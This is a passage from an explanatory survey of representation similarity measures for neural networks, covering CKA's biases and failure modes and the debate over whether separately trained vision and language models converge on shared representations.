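This is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The smaller the width σ, the closer two vectors must be to count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that enlarging the whole space doesn't change CKA. With a fraction of 0.8, CKA for the three inputs rises from 0 to 0.39, while the square and the rectangle still score about 0.85. In most of their experiments, the linear and RBF versions gave similar results, and they used the linear one by default.

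### Matching layers across ten networks

It is hard to say which similarity measure is right, because there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. Kornblith and colleagues devised a test that has one. They trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. They left out the final output layer, so guessing among the other nine would be right about 11 percent of the time. The percentages of correct matches were:

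| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 |

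The CCA measures did about as well as guessing or worse, while linear CKA was almost always right. Normalisation accounts for much of CKA's success, because without it the score is HSIC, which was right only 22.2 percent of the time. CCA probably failed because it gives all directions equal weight. The theorem about wide layers doesn't explain the failure, because the test used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, far more than the roughly 16,000 units in the widest layers.

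The test is strong evidence against CCA for image networks, but not for transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated it with ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as inputs. Every measure did far better than chance, and which one did best depended on where in each layer they read the vectors. At one point linear CKA found 95.6 percent of the matches and the mean squared canonical correlation found 87.8 percent. At another, linear CKA found 73.6 percent and the mean squared canonical correlation 95.2 percent. The RBF version of CKA with σ = 0.4 was the most reliable overall, at 89.1 to 98.1 percent.

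CKA also revealed a fault in very deep image networks. Accuracy rose from 93.9 percent with 10 layers to 94.8 percent with 18, but fell to 91.3 percent with 66. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they added little. Kornblith and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier on each layer, and found that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

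### Similar representations, different units

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) used these measures on language models, including ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. They ran all the models on the same English sentences and compared every layer with every other. One of their measures paired each unit in one layer with the most correlated unit in the other, then averaged these correlations.

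By this measure, layers of the same model were similar, while different models had little in common. CKA, however, showed considerable similarity between different models. Both results can be true because two models can contain the same information in different combinations of units, as in the example of the sums and differences.

Models in the same family were the most similar. To find out why, Wu and colleagues looked at a version of ELMo built as a transformer instead of a recurrent network. Its layers resembled those of the other ELMo models and GPT more than those of BERT or XLNet. ELMo and GPT both learn by predicting the next word (ELMo does so in both directions), whereas BERT fills in hidden words, so the training task seems to matter considerably. The families also differ in their training texts, which Wu and colleagues couldn't control for. Even untrained models with random weights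 were more similar within a family than across families, so some of the similarity comes from the design alone.

The lower layers were more alike across models than the higher ones, presumably because they are closer to the input, which is the same for every model.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Comparing a model with a later version of itself avoids many of these complications. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet, which means training the finished models further on specific tasks, and measured the CKA between the layers before and after. The top layers had changed the most. This suggested that the bottom layers could be left as they were, so the researchers tried freezing half of BERT's layers during fine-tuning. The percentages of correct answers were:

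| Frozen layers | Sentiment | Entailment | Does the sentence answer the question? | Do the two questions match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 84.1 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| Bottom six | 93.0 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Top six | 92.0 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 |

Freezing the bottom six layers barely reduced performance and cut the computation for the updates by more than half. But freezing the top six lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, so updating the layers that changed most was not essential either.

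Newer studies find the same pattern in much larger models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after training on examples of good answers. CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the later layers changed most, across four models.

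Zhao, Gong and colleagues drew a different practical lesson from this than Wu's group did. When they fine-tuned only the middle layers, which had changed little, the model solved 37.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28 percent for the standard method, which updates all layers. Training only the top fifth of the layers did worse. A low CKA therefore shows which layers' representations changed, but those layers are not necessarily the most useful ones to train further.

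The kind of training also affects how much a model's representations change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on new tasks, either by training it to imitate example answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones. They compared each result with the original model on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation, although both versions had learned the new task about equally well. The 0.56 isn't comparable with the figures for OLMo 2, which come from ordinary CKA and a different model.

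The version trained by imitation had also forgotten more of its earlier abilities. In a small image experiment, the change in the output probabilities on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while the change in representation, measured by how far the internal vectors had moved, accounted for only 52 to 55 percent.

CKA can also be high even when the vectors have changed a lot. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, while the tuned version processed text it had written. For each of eight features, such as how uncertain the model was about a token, the researchers averaged the vectors at different levels of the feature. The cosines between the two models' averages were negative for all eight features, but CKA was at least 0.79 for six of them. The averages pointed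 in new directions but largely kept their arrangement relative to one another, and CKA is designed to be unaffected by that kind of change.

A CKA score near 1 also does not mean that the model behaves as before. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared three models before and after reinforcement learning and found a CKA above 0.998 on three sets of inputs. Yet they report that reinforcement learning raised scores on a difficult science test by 17 to 28 points when the models' earlier training had included science data.

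## When similarity scores mislead

Two models can get a high CKA score because they have many units, or because both respond strongly to the same few inputs, even if they have little else in common. They can also get a low score while performing the same task equally well. Most of these faults have a known cause, and some are simple to fix.

### Few inputs and many units

Suppose 100 inputs pass through two unrelated models, each with 10,000 units whose values are random numbers with a mean of 0 and an average square of 1. The dot product of an input's vector with itself is a sum of 10,000 squares, so it is about 10,000. The dot product of two different inputs' vectors is typically around 100 in size, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Both Gram matrices therefore have large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. CKA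 is about 0.99 only because both matrices share this large diagonal.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For n inputs and models with p and q units, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ √[ p/(p + n + 1) · q/(q + n + 1) ]

Two unrelated models compared on 1,024 inputs get a similarity score of about 0.01 if each has 10 units, 0.50 if each has 1,024 units, and 0.91 if each has 10,000 units.

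The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. One sets the diagonal entries of both Gram matrices to zero and then centers the other entries with a slightly different formula:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)), for i ≠ j

Here rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two resulting tables. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated data. The square and the rectangle from the previous section, which have only four inputs, score 0.69 by this formula instead of 0.86. Le Song and colleagues derived the underlying estimator in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper, but researchers have continued to publish the uncorrected score.

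The difference matters most in neuroscience, where recordings are expensive and inputs are few. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures. As controls, they shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures, or replaced them with random numbers. The uncorrected score was high even for the random numbers. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, it was as high with shuffled recordings as with correctly matched ones. Debiased CKA was about zero for both controls and for all MEG recordings. It was slightly positive only for correctly matched brain scans (fMRI), so most of the apparent agreement did not depend on what people were looking at.

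Noise can raise the uncorrected score. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted a language model to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 captions, and compared its internal vectors with those of an image model for the matching pictures. Averaging the vectors over all the words the model generated gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, versus 0.29 for the best single position. To check that the gain didn't come from averaging alone, they added random noise to the averaged vectors. Uncorrected CKA rose. Debiased CKA fell when captions and pictures matched, and stayed about the same when the pairs were shuffled. Uncorrected CKA probably rose because independent noise makes each vector less similar to the others but not to itself, which again gives the Gram matrix a heavy diagonal.

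### A few inputs can decide the score

Leaving out the diagonal doesn't help when a few inputs have much longer vectors than the rest. Suppose two models have one unit each, and on four inputs the first model's unit has the values 1, 1, −1, −1 and the second's has 1, −1, 1, −1. For single units, linear CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0 here. If a fifth input produces a value of 20 in both models, CKA rises to 0.98, although the units are still uncorrelated on the other four inputs.

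Something similar happens in large image networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compared every pair of layers in a network and plotted the similarity scores as a heat map. In very deep or very wide networks, the map showed a large bright square, meaning that many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. Kornblith's earlier study had found such layers in its deepest network and treated them as a fault. The new study used the corrected estimator, so the squares weren't caused by having too few inputs. They depended on the size of the network relative to its training data, since narrower networks also developed them when trained on fewer images.

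Within a block, one principal component accounted for most of the variation in each layer. CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their strengths, so in such layers it mostly measures whether the strongest components match. Removing the strongest component from each layer made the blocks almost disappear. Some of the layers in a block could also be removed without much loss of accuracy, which fits the idea that they added little. But the blocks of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights had little in common.

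*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* provided the explanation two years later. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked at which images produced the strong component. Most images had small values on it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another of the same design. A plain blue square activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, but a plain white square did not.

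When the researchers left the most dominant 10 percent of images out of the comparison, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, leaving out 1 percent was enough. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks. The blocks are a real property of these networks, because the layers pass on a huge response to certain backgrounds. But a high score between two such layers is weak evidence that they represent the other images similarly, and a low score between two networks may only mean that one responds most strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones.

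### Changing the score without changing the network

An outlier can also hide a similarity. If two single-unit models both output 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0 for five inputs, their CKA is 1. Changing the last value to 20 in one model lowers CKA to 0.01, although the other four values are unchanged.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. Take a centered representation and make a copy in which a fraction ρ of the inputs stay in place while all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

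[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · (|m|²/V) · √D

Here m is the average vector of the inputs that stayed, V is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions. If the principal components have strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on, D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². D is 10 for ten equally strong components and close to 1 if one component dominates.

The formula makes sense because, once the shift is large, the copy's Gram matrix shows almost nothing except which inputs moved. CKA then measures only how far apart the original had placed the moved and unmoved inputs. Because of centering, moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers single outliers. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier whose original length was typical, and an effective dimension of 25, the limit is about 0.0001 × 1 × 5 = 0.0005.

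Such a shift need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, that layer's output doesn't change. In a classifier, moving the representations of all the images in one class parallel to the boundary between two classes lowers CKA, but the same boundary still separates the classes with the same margin.

Davari and colleagues also used optimisation to raise or lower the CKA scores of trained networks without substantially changing the networks' behaviour. This shows that such changes are possible but doesn't show that they are common. The dominant images are better evidence that ordinary training can move a few inputs far from the rest.

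### Measures that disagree

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging a similarity measure like a medical test. It should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They compared CKA, projection-weighted CCA and the Procrustes distance, which is the error left after scaling two representations to the same overall size and rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

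The specificity test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so the random starting weights affected the score more than large differences in depth did. CKA did much better, scoring the two seventh layers as more alike than layers 7 and 4 or layers 7 and 10 of one model. The Procrustes distance gave the correct ordering only when the layers within a model were at least four or five apart.

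For sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, weakest first, and trained a linear probe to recognise positive and negative film reviews from what was left. They counted a change as detectable once the measured distance exceeded the distance between models with different starting weights. The probe started at 80 percent accuracy, and guessing would give 50 percent:

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
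|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore failed to detect a loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. This can happen because CKA squares the strength of each component, which gives strong components most of the weight. Suppose a representation has one component of strength 20 and fifty of strength 1. Deleting all fifty removes 71 percent of the total variation, but the CKA between the original and what remains is still √(400/450) = 0.94. The Procrustes distance uses the strengths without squaring them and comes to 2 − 2√(20/70) = 0.93, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2. The mean canonical correlation counts every component equally and drops to 1/51, or 0.02.

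Both extremes are defensible, because faint components can be noise or can contain exactly what a task needs. Ding and colleagues then ran larger tests, 30,480 comparisons in all, to check how well each measure tracked differences in accuracy. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, though it dates from 1966 and had been mostly absent from papers on newer measures. In one group of tests, on accuracy with unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

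### Noisy training data

A low score can be correct and still invite the wrong conclusion. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of the same kind of noisy data. They then measured how well knowing an input's nearest neighbour in one network helps to predict how close the two inputs are in the other. (This measure isn't CKA, and the sample size in the title is the number of training examples, not the number of inputs in the comparison.)

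For a simple two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input values per example, and let R be the signal-to-noise ratio. Then

correlation = R / (R + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

correlation = αR / (R + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

Their measure of alignment rises with this correlation. For inputs of 200 values, the formula gives:

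| Training examples | R = 1 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 180 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Less noise makes the networks more alike at every sample size except 200. More data also makes them more alike at first, but the trend reverses as the number of examples approaches 200. At that point, each network is just flexible enough to fit every example exactly, including its noise. The two samples contain different noise, so the similarity between the networks falls to zero. With many more examples, the noise averages out. Umar and Laio found the same dip in small nonlinear networks, though not all the way to zero. They also found it in image classifiers after replacing some of the training labels with random ones to create noise.

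More closely aligned networks also did not always perform better. When the linear networks had plenty of data, those trained at different noise levels made equally large errors on new examples but differed in how closely pairs of them agreed. With very little data, the networks that agreed more performed worse. Before attributing a low score to a difference in design, researchers should therefore check whether two networks of the same design, trained on different samples of the data, score any higher.

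### Symmetric inputs

Symmetry in the inputs can make two equally good versions of one representation look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with a model of four units that represent a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative.

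In one version, the preferred directions are east, north, west and south. If the inputs are the same four directions, each input activates exactly one unit, with a value of 1, and the activations for different inputs have a dot product of 0. In the other version, the preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each input now activates two units, each with a value of about 0.71, and neighboring inputs share a unit, so their activations have a dot product of 0.5. The CKA between the two versions is √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is the lowest score that any two versions of this representation can have.

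If all directions matter equally, the two versions have no useful difference, because a linear readout can recover the input's direction exactly from either. CKA ignores rotations of activation space, but turning the preferred directions isn't such a rotation, since it changes which inputs activate the same unit.

With more units of the same width, the effect shrinks quickly. But training can make many units respond alike, or silence most of them, so a network with fifteen units effectively has four. The effect also appeared in 1,000 small networks that learned to reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91), but preferred angles were almost uncorrelated with how well the networks reconstructed the images (0.03).

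Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't think this is necessarily a flaw. A neuroscientist may want to know whether each unit responds to one thing or to a mixture, and the score reflects this difference. And if some directions are special for the task, as upright is for reading letters, the two versions are no longer equally good for it.

### Similarity as agreement between readouts

In 2024 Sarah Harvey, David Lipshutz and Alex Williams showed that many similarity measures, including CKA and CCA, can be interpreted as comparing what linear readouts can decode from two representations. A linear readout is a weighted sum of units used to approximate a target, a list z with one value per input.

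A very simple readout gives each unit a weight equal to its dot product with the target. For a centered representation X, the weights are Xᵀz and the outputs are XXᵀz, or Kz, where K is the Gram matrix. The same readout on the second model gives Lz. If the entries of z are random and independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

average of (Kz)·(Lz) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

The right-hand side is the numerator of CKA, apart from a factor that cancels. Dividing by the typical sizes of Kz and Lz gives CKA. Linear CKA therefore measures how well two simple readouts agree, averaged over all possible targets.

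Least squares with a very strong penalty on large weights gives this readout, up to an overall scale. Without a penalty, each readout comes as close to the target as its representation allows, and the same calculation gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Readouts from the square and the rectangle can both reproduce the two input coordinates perfectly, so their CCA score is 1. The simple readout multiplies the two coordinates by 4 and 4 in the square, but by 16 and 4 in the rectangle. The cosine between (4, 4) and (16, 4) is 0.86, which is the CKA from before.

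This view accounts for several of the faults. CKA barely changes when low-variance components are deleted, because a strongly penalised readout barely uses them, although a probe for a particular task may depend on them. CCA becomes useless when units outnumber inputs, because an unpenalised readout can then usually reproduce any target. The shift in Davari's theorem lowers CKA because it affects the simple readout, although a readout trained for the network's own task could be unaffected. The remaining weakness is that the scores average over all targets, while a real network has to compute only a few of them.

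### Making a comparison more reliable

Debiased CKA is a sensible default, particularly when units outnumber inputs. It uses the same Gram matrices as ordinary CKA, so it adds almost no computation.

A shuffled baseline, like the one in RSA, works for any similarity measure and is useful even with the correction. But it won't detect a dominant image that both models respond to, because shuffling breaks up that match too. It is therefore worth recomputing the score without the inputs that have the longest vectors.

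A second measure helps most if it weights the components differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) separates measures that align two spaces, such as the Procrustes distance, from those that compare their internal structure, such as CKA and RSA. Using one of each kind is a good start. Wang and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours and found the same overall pattern, which makes it less likely that the pattern was an artifact of CKA.

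Finally, one has to look at the models' behavior. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* points out that models with the same outputs can have very different representations, although different outputs do imply that the representations differ in some layer, unless the final layer explains the difference. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) uses behavior to test the similarity measures themselves, for example by checking whether lower similarity goes with larger differences in accuracy.

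A more direct check is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on two sets of photographs. The two methods sometimes gave very different results on images that the first network could not tell apart from the originals. A stitching score is also easier to interpret because it measures how well the combined network performs, which a CKA of 0.8 does not.

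## Do separately trained models come to represent things alike?

Researchers can track similarity scores across many models to see whether models become more alike as they improve. "Alike" can mean that two models get a high similarity score, that one model's vectors can replace the other's, or that both models compute their answers in the same way. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the next.

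### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world, and better models supposedly recover more of that world.

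Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, but it showed only a weak trend. They considered it too strict for their purpose, because it also compares how two models relate things that have little to do with each other, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They instead used mutual nearest neighbours, which measures how often two models agree on which inputs are closest. For each input i, one lists its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and calculates

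score = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists, and the numerator counts the inputs on both. To compare a vision model with a language model, one gives the first a set of pictures and the second their captions. Suppose that k is 3 and the nearest neighbours of a lighthouse picture are a pier, a ship and a cliff, while those of its caption are the captions of the ship, the cliff and a storm. The two lists share two of three entries, so this input scores 0.67.

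In a comparison of 78 vision models on 19 image classification tasks, the models that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly to one another. Shared training data could explain part of this, because many of the models had learned from small or artificial sets of images.

More surprisingly, in a test on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score, with k = 10, was only 0.16, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

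### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which should keep large models from arriving at different, needlessly complicated ones.

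They also give a mathematical argument, which extends the PMI factorisation from words to events. Imagine a world made up of separate events, and a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. This is the same task as negative sampling in skip-gram, and the best dot product is again

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share either. Two pictures then occur together as often as their captions do, so the PMI tables for pictures and captions are identical. The vision model and the language model therefore have the same Gram matrix, apart from a constant that centering removes.

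In this ideal world, the two models would have a CKA of 1. By this argument, their overall geometry should match, but the main evidence concerns only near neighbours. Real pictures and captions also don't correspond one to one. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the models can converge only as far as their inputs share information.

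Others accept the trend but dispute what the models are converging on. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics yields only a co-occurrence statistic of the data, and that this doesn't justify the comparison with Plato. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models of all kinds converge on the structure of language.

### Calibrating the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether model size alone could produce the trend. Wider models have more units, which raises CKA when there are few inputs. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances of a high score by luck, while comparing two 40-layer models gives 1,600.

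Null calibration corrects for both by judging the score against scores from shuffled inputs:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, so that pictures no longer match their captions. Compute all the scores again and take the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 200.
4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed.
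5. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose two small models score 0.45 with a threshold of 0.36, and two large models score 0.62 with a threshold of 0.55. The calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.16, so most of the large models' apparent advantage disappears. It is essential to take the highest score across all pairs of layers after every shuffle, because calibrating each pair separately would not correct for choosing the best-scoring pair.

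Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same number of Wikipedia pictures and captions as the original study. They then correlated the scores with how good the language models were:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

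After calibration, the trend in overall geometry mostly disappeared, while the trend in near neighbours was unaffected. When each input's k nearest neighbours are compared among n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on the models' width. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no similarity after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs were close together but not in how close they were.

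Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. They say it "refines rather than refutes" the platonic one, since two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. But it is much weaker than the claim that models converge on a shared model of reality. The original experiment still stands, because it relied on neighbours, but the new hypothesis provides little support for the mathematical argument, which predicts matching Gram matrices.

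### How near is a near neighbour?

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore looked for neighbours in much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). Among millions of pictures, a vision model and a language model may make different but reasonable matches. The vision model may match a photo of a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches the photo's caption with one about the same make of car.

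For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but the models shared fewer than one in a hundred neighbours. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model evidently group things into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. If so, the original test was never very local, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 percent.

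The trend also weakened for newer language models. A line relating older models' scores on reasoning and knowledge tests to their similarity to a vision model predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have.

Huh and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that more detailed captions made the two kinds of model represent things more similarly, as one would expect if short captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the similarity stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and was still well below the similarity between two vision models.

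Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) offered a partial defence in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They tested 21 language models, including newer ones, on several sets of captions. Similarity to a vision model correlated with general knowledge at only 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions, but at 0.66 for detailed descriptions that people wrote for each picture. The correlation was still 0.59 after a program cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the reason. The Wikipedia captions may be too noisy to show the trend. However, scores for mathematical problem-solving did not correlate significantly with similarity.

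The scores themselves were also higher with good captions, at just over 0.3, though still below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their results re-establish the trend for broad categories but don't address the objection about details.

### Interchangeable representations

A more practical test is whether one model's vectors work in another model. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes several stitching experiments in which they do. For example, a single linear layer with a constant added can join image networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Huh and colleagues cite a similar result in which one linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough to produce good picture captions.

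Fitting such a layer normally requires training on examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text-embedding models without any paired passages. These models give a whole passage one vector. Their method, vec2vec, is similar to mapping word vectors between languages without a dictionary, but it uses neural networks instead of a rotation. They trained it on two separate sets of a million passages, one for each model.

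The networks convert both models' vectors to a shared space, and from there to either model's own space. As in the word-vector method, the translator is trained to produce vectors that discriminators cannot distinguish from real ones. Training also penalizes the translator if a vector changes when translated to the other model's space and back, or if translation changes the dot products between passages. In a test on one pair of models, removing either penalty lowered accuracy from 91 percent to 0.

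Jha and colleagues scored the translations by checking whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vectors for 8,191 other passages. For models built on different base networks, this was true of 82 to 100 percent of passages, compared with almost none without translation. Three of the models were built on BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation, so the high scores for those pairs add little evidence that the translation works.

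The average cosine between translated and correct vectors reached 0.92, but cosines are a poor guide to how many passages a method can match. For one pair of models, vec2vec had a cosine of 0.87 and matched 95 percent of passages, while a simpler method had a cosine of 0.85 and matched none.

The method has clear limits:

- On medical records, which differ from the training passages, it matched only 1 to 60 percent between models with different base networks.
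- For translations to or from CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, the range was 0 to 72 percent.
- Training was unreliable. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 percent accuracy, and the main results come from the best of several runs.

Jha and colleagues call their result evidence for a "strong" platonic hypothesis, though it covers only models with the same kind of data and the same training objective. The result is still impressive, because a translator trained without paired examples can succeed only if the two spaces have similar shapes. It also shows that a stolen database of vectors can reveal private text. Another program used only translated vectors to recover some information about up to 80 percent of a sample of 50 company emails.

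### When a hard task leaves few solutions

Two models could have interchangeable vectors and still differ in their individual units. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which the units must match too. The name comes from an earlier idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, an idea Huh and colleagues also use.

Yamins and Nayebi call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if each unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other, apart from scale. For example, if model A has units z₁ and z₂, and model B has units z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the layers are weakly but not strongly aligned. Many networks next apply a function that replaces negative values with zero, so each unit's output has a bend where its value crosses zero. Model A's outputs bend where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0, and model B's bend where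 z₁ = −z₂ or z₁ = z₂. No linear map can move a bend, so if the bends affect the next layer, the two models can't be weakly aligned at that layer.

It follows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, every unit whose bend matters must have a counterpart. This gives a lower limit on how many units match:

fraction of matching units ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest such units that a network of the same design needs to solve the task. If a task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80 percent of them must match. In this theory, a hard task is one with a large m.

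A second theorem extends this result to earlier layers. If two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at a late layer, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, except for a vanishingly small share of possible weights.

Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to test whether real networks meet these demanding assumptions. Large networks often have redundant parts. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, for example, could remove some layers from theirs with little loss of accuracy. The theorems also concern networks that solve the same task, so they don't directly explain why a vision model should resemble a language model. For transformers, individual units match inside the attention and feedforward parts, but not in the running vector that connects the layers.

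The theory also shows how CKA can miss a close match. Four copies of a unit contribute as much to a dot product as one unit with values twice as large. Replacing the first unit of the square in the earlier example with four copies therefore gives the same dot products as the rectangle. This lowers CKA from 1 to 0.86, although both models have the same kinds of unit.

### Similar vectors, different computation

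Models can also score high on similarity without reasoning alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so much of the similarity may come from their shared design.

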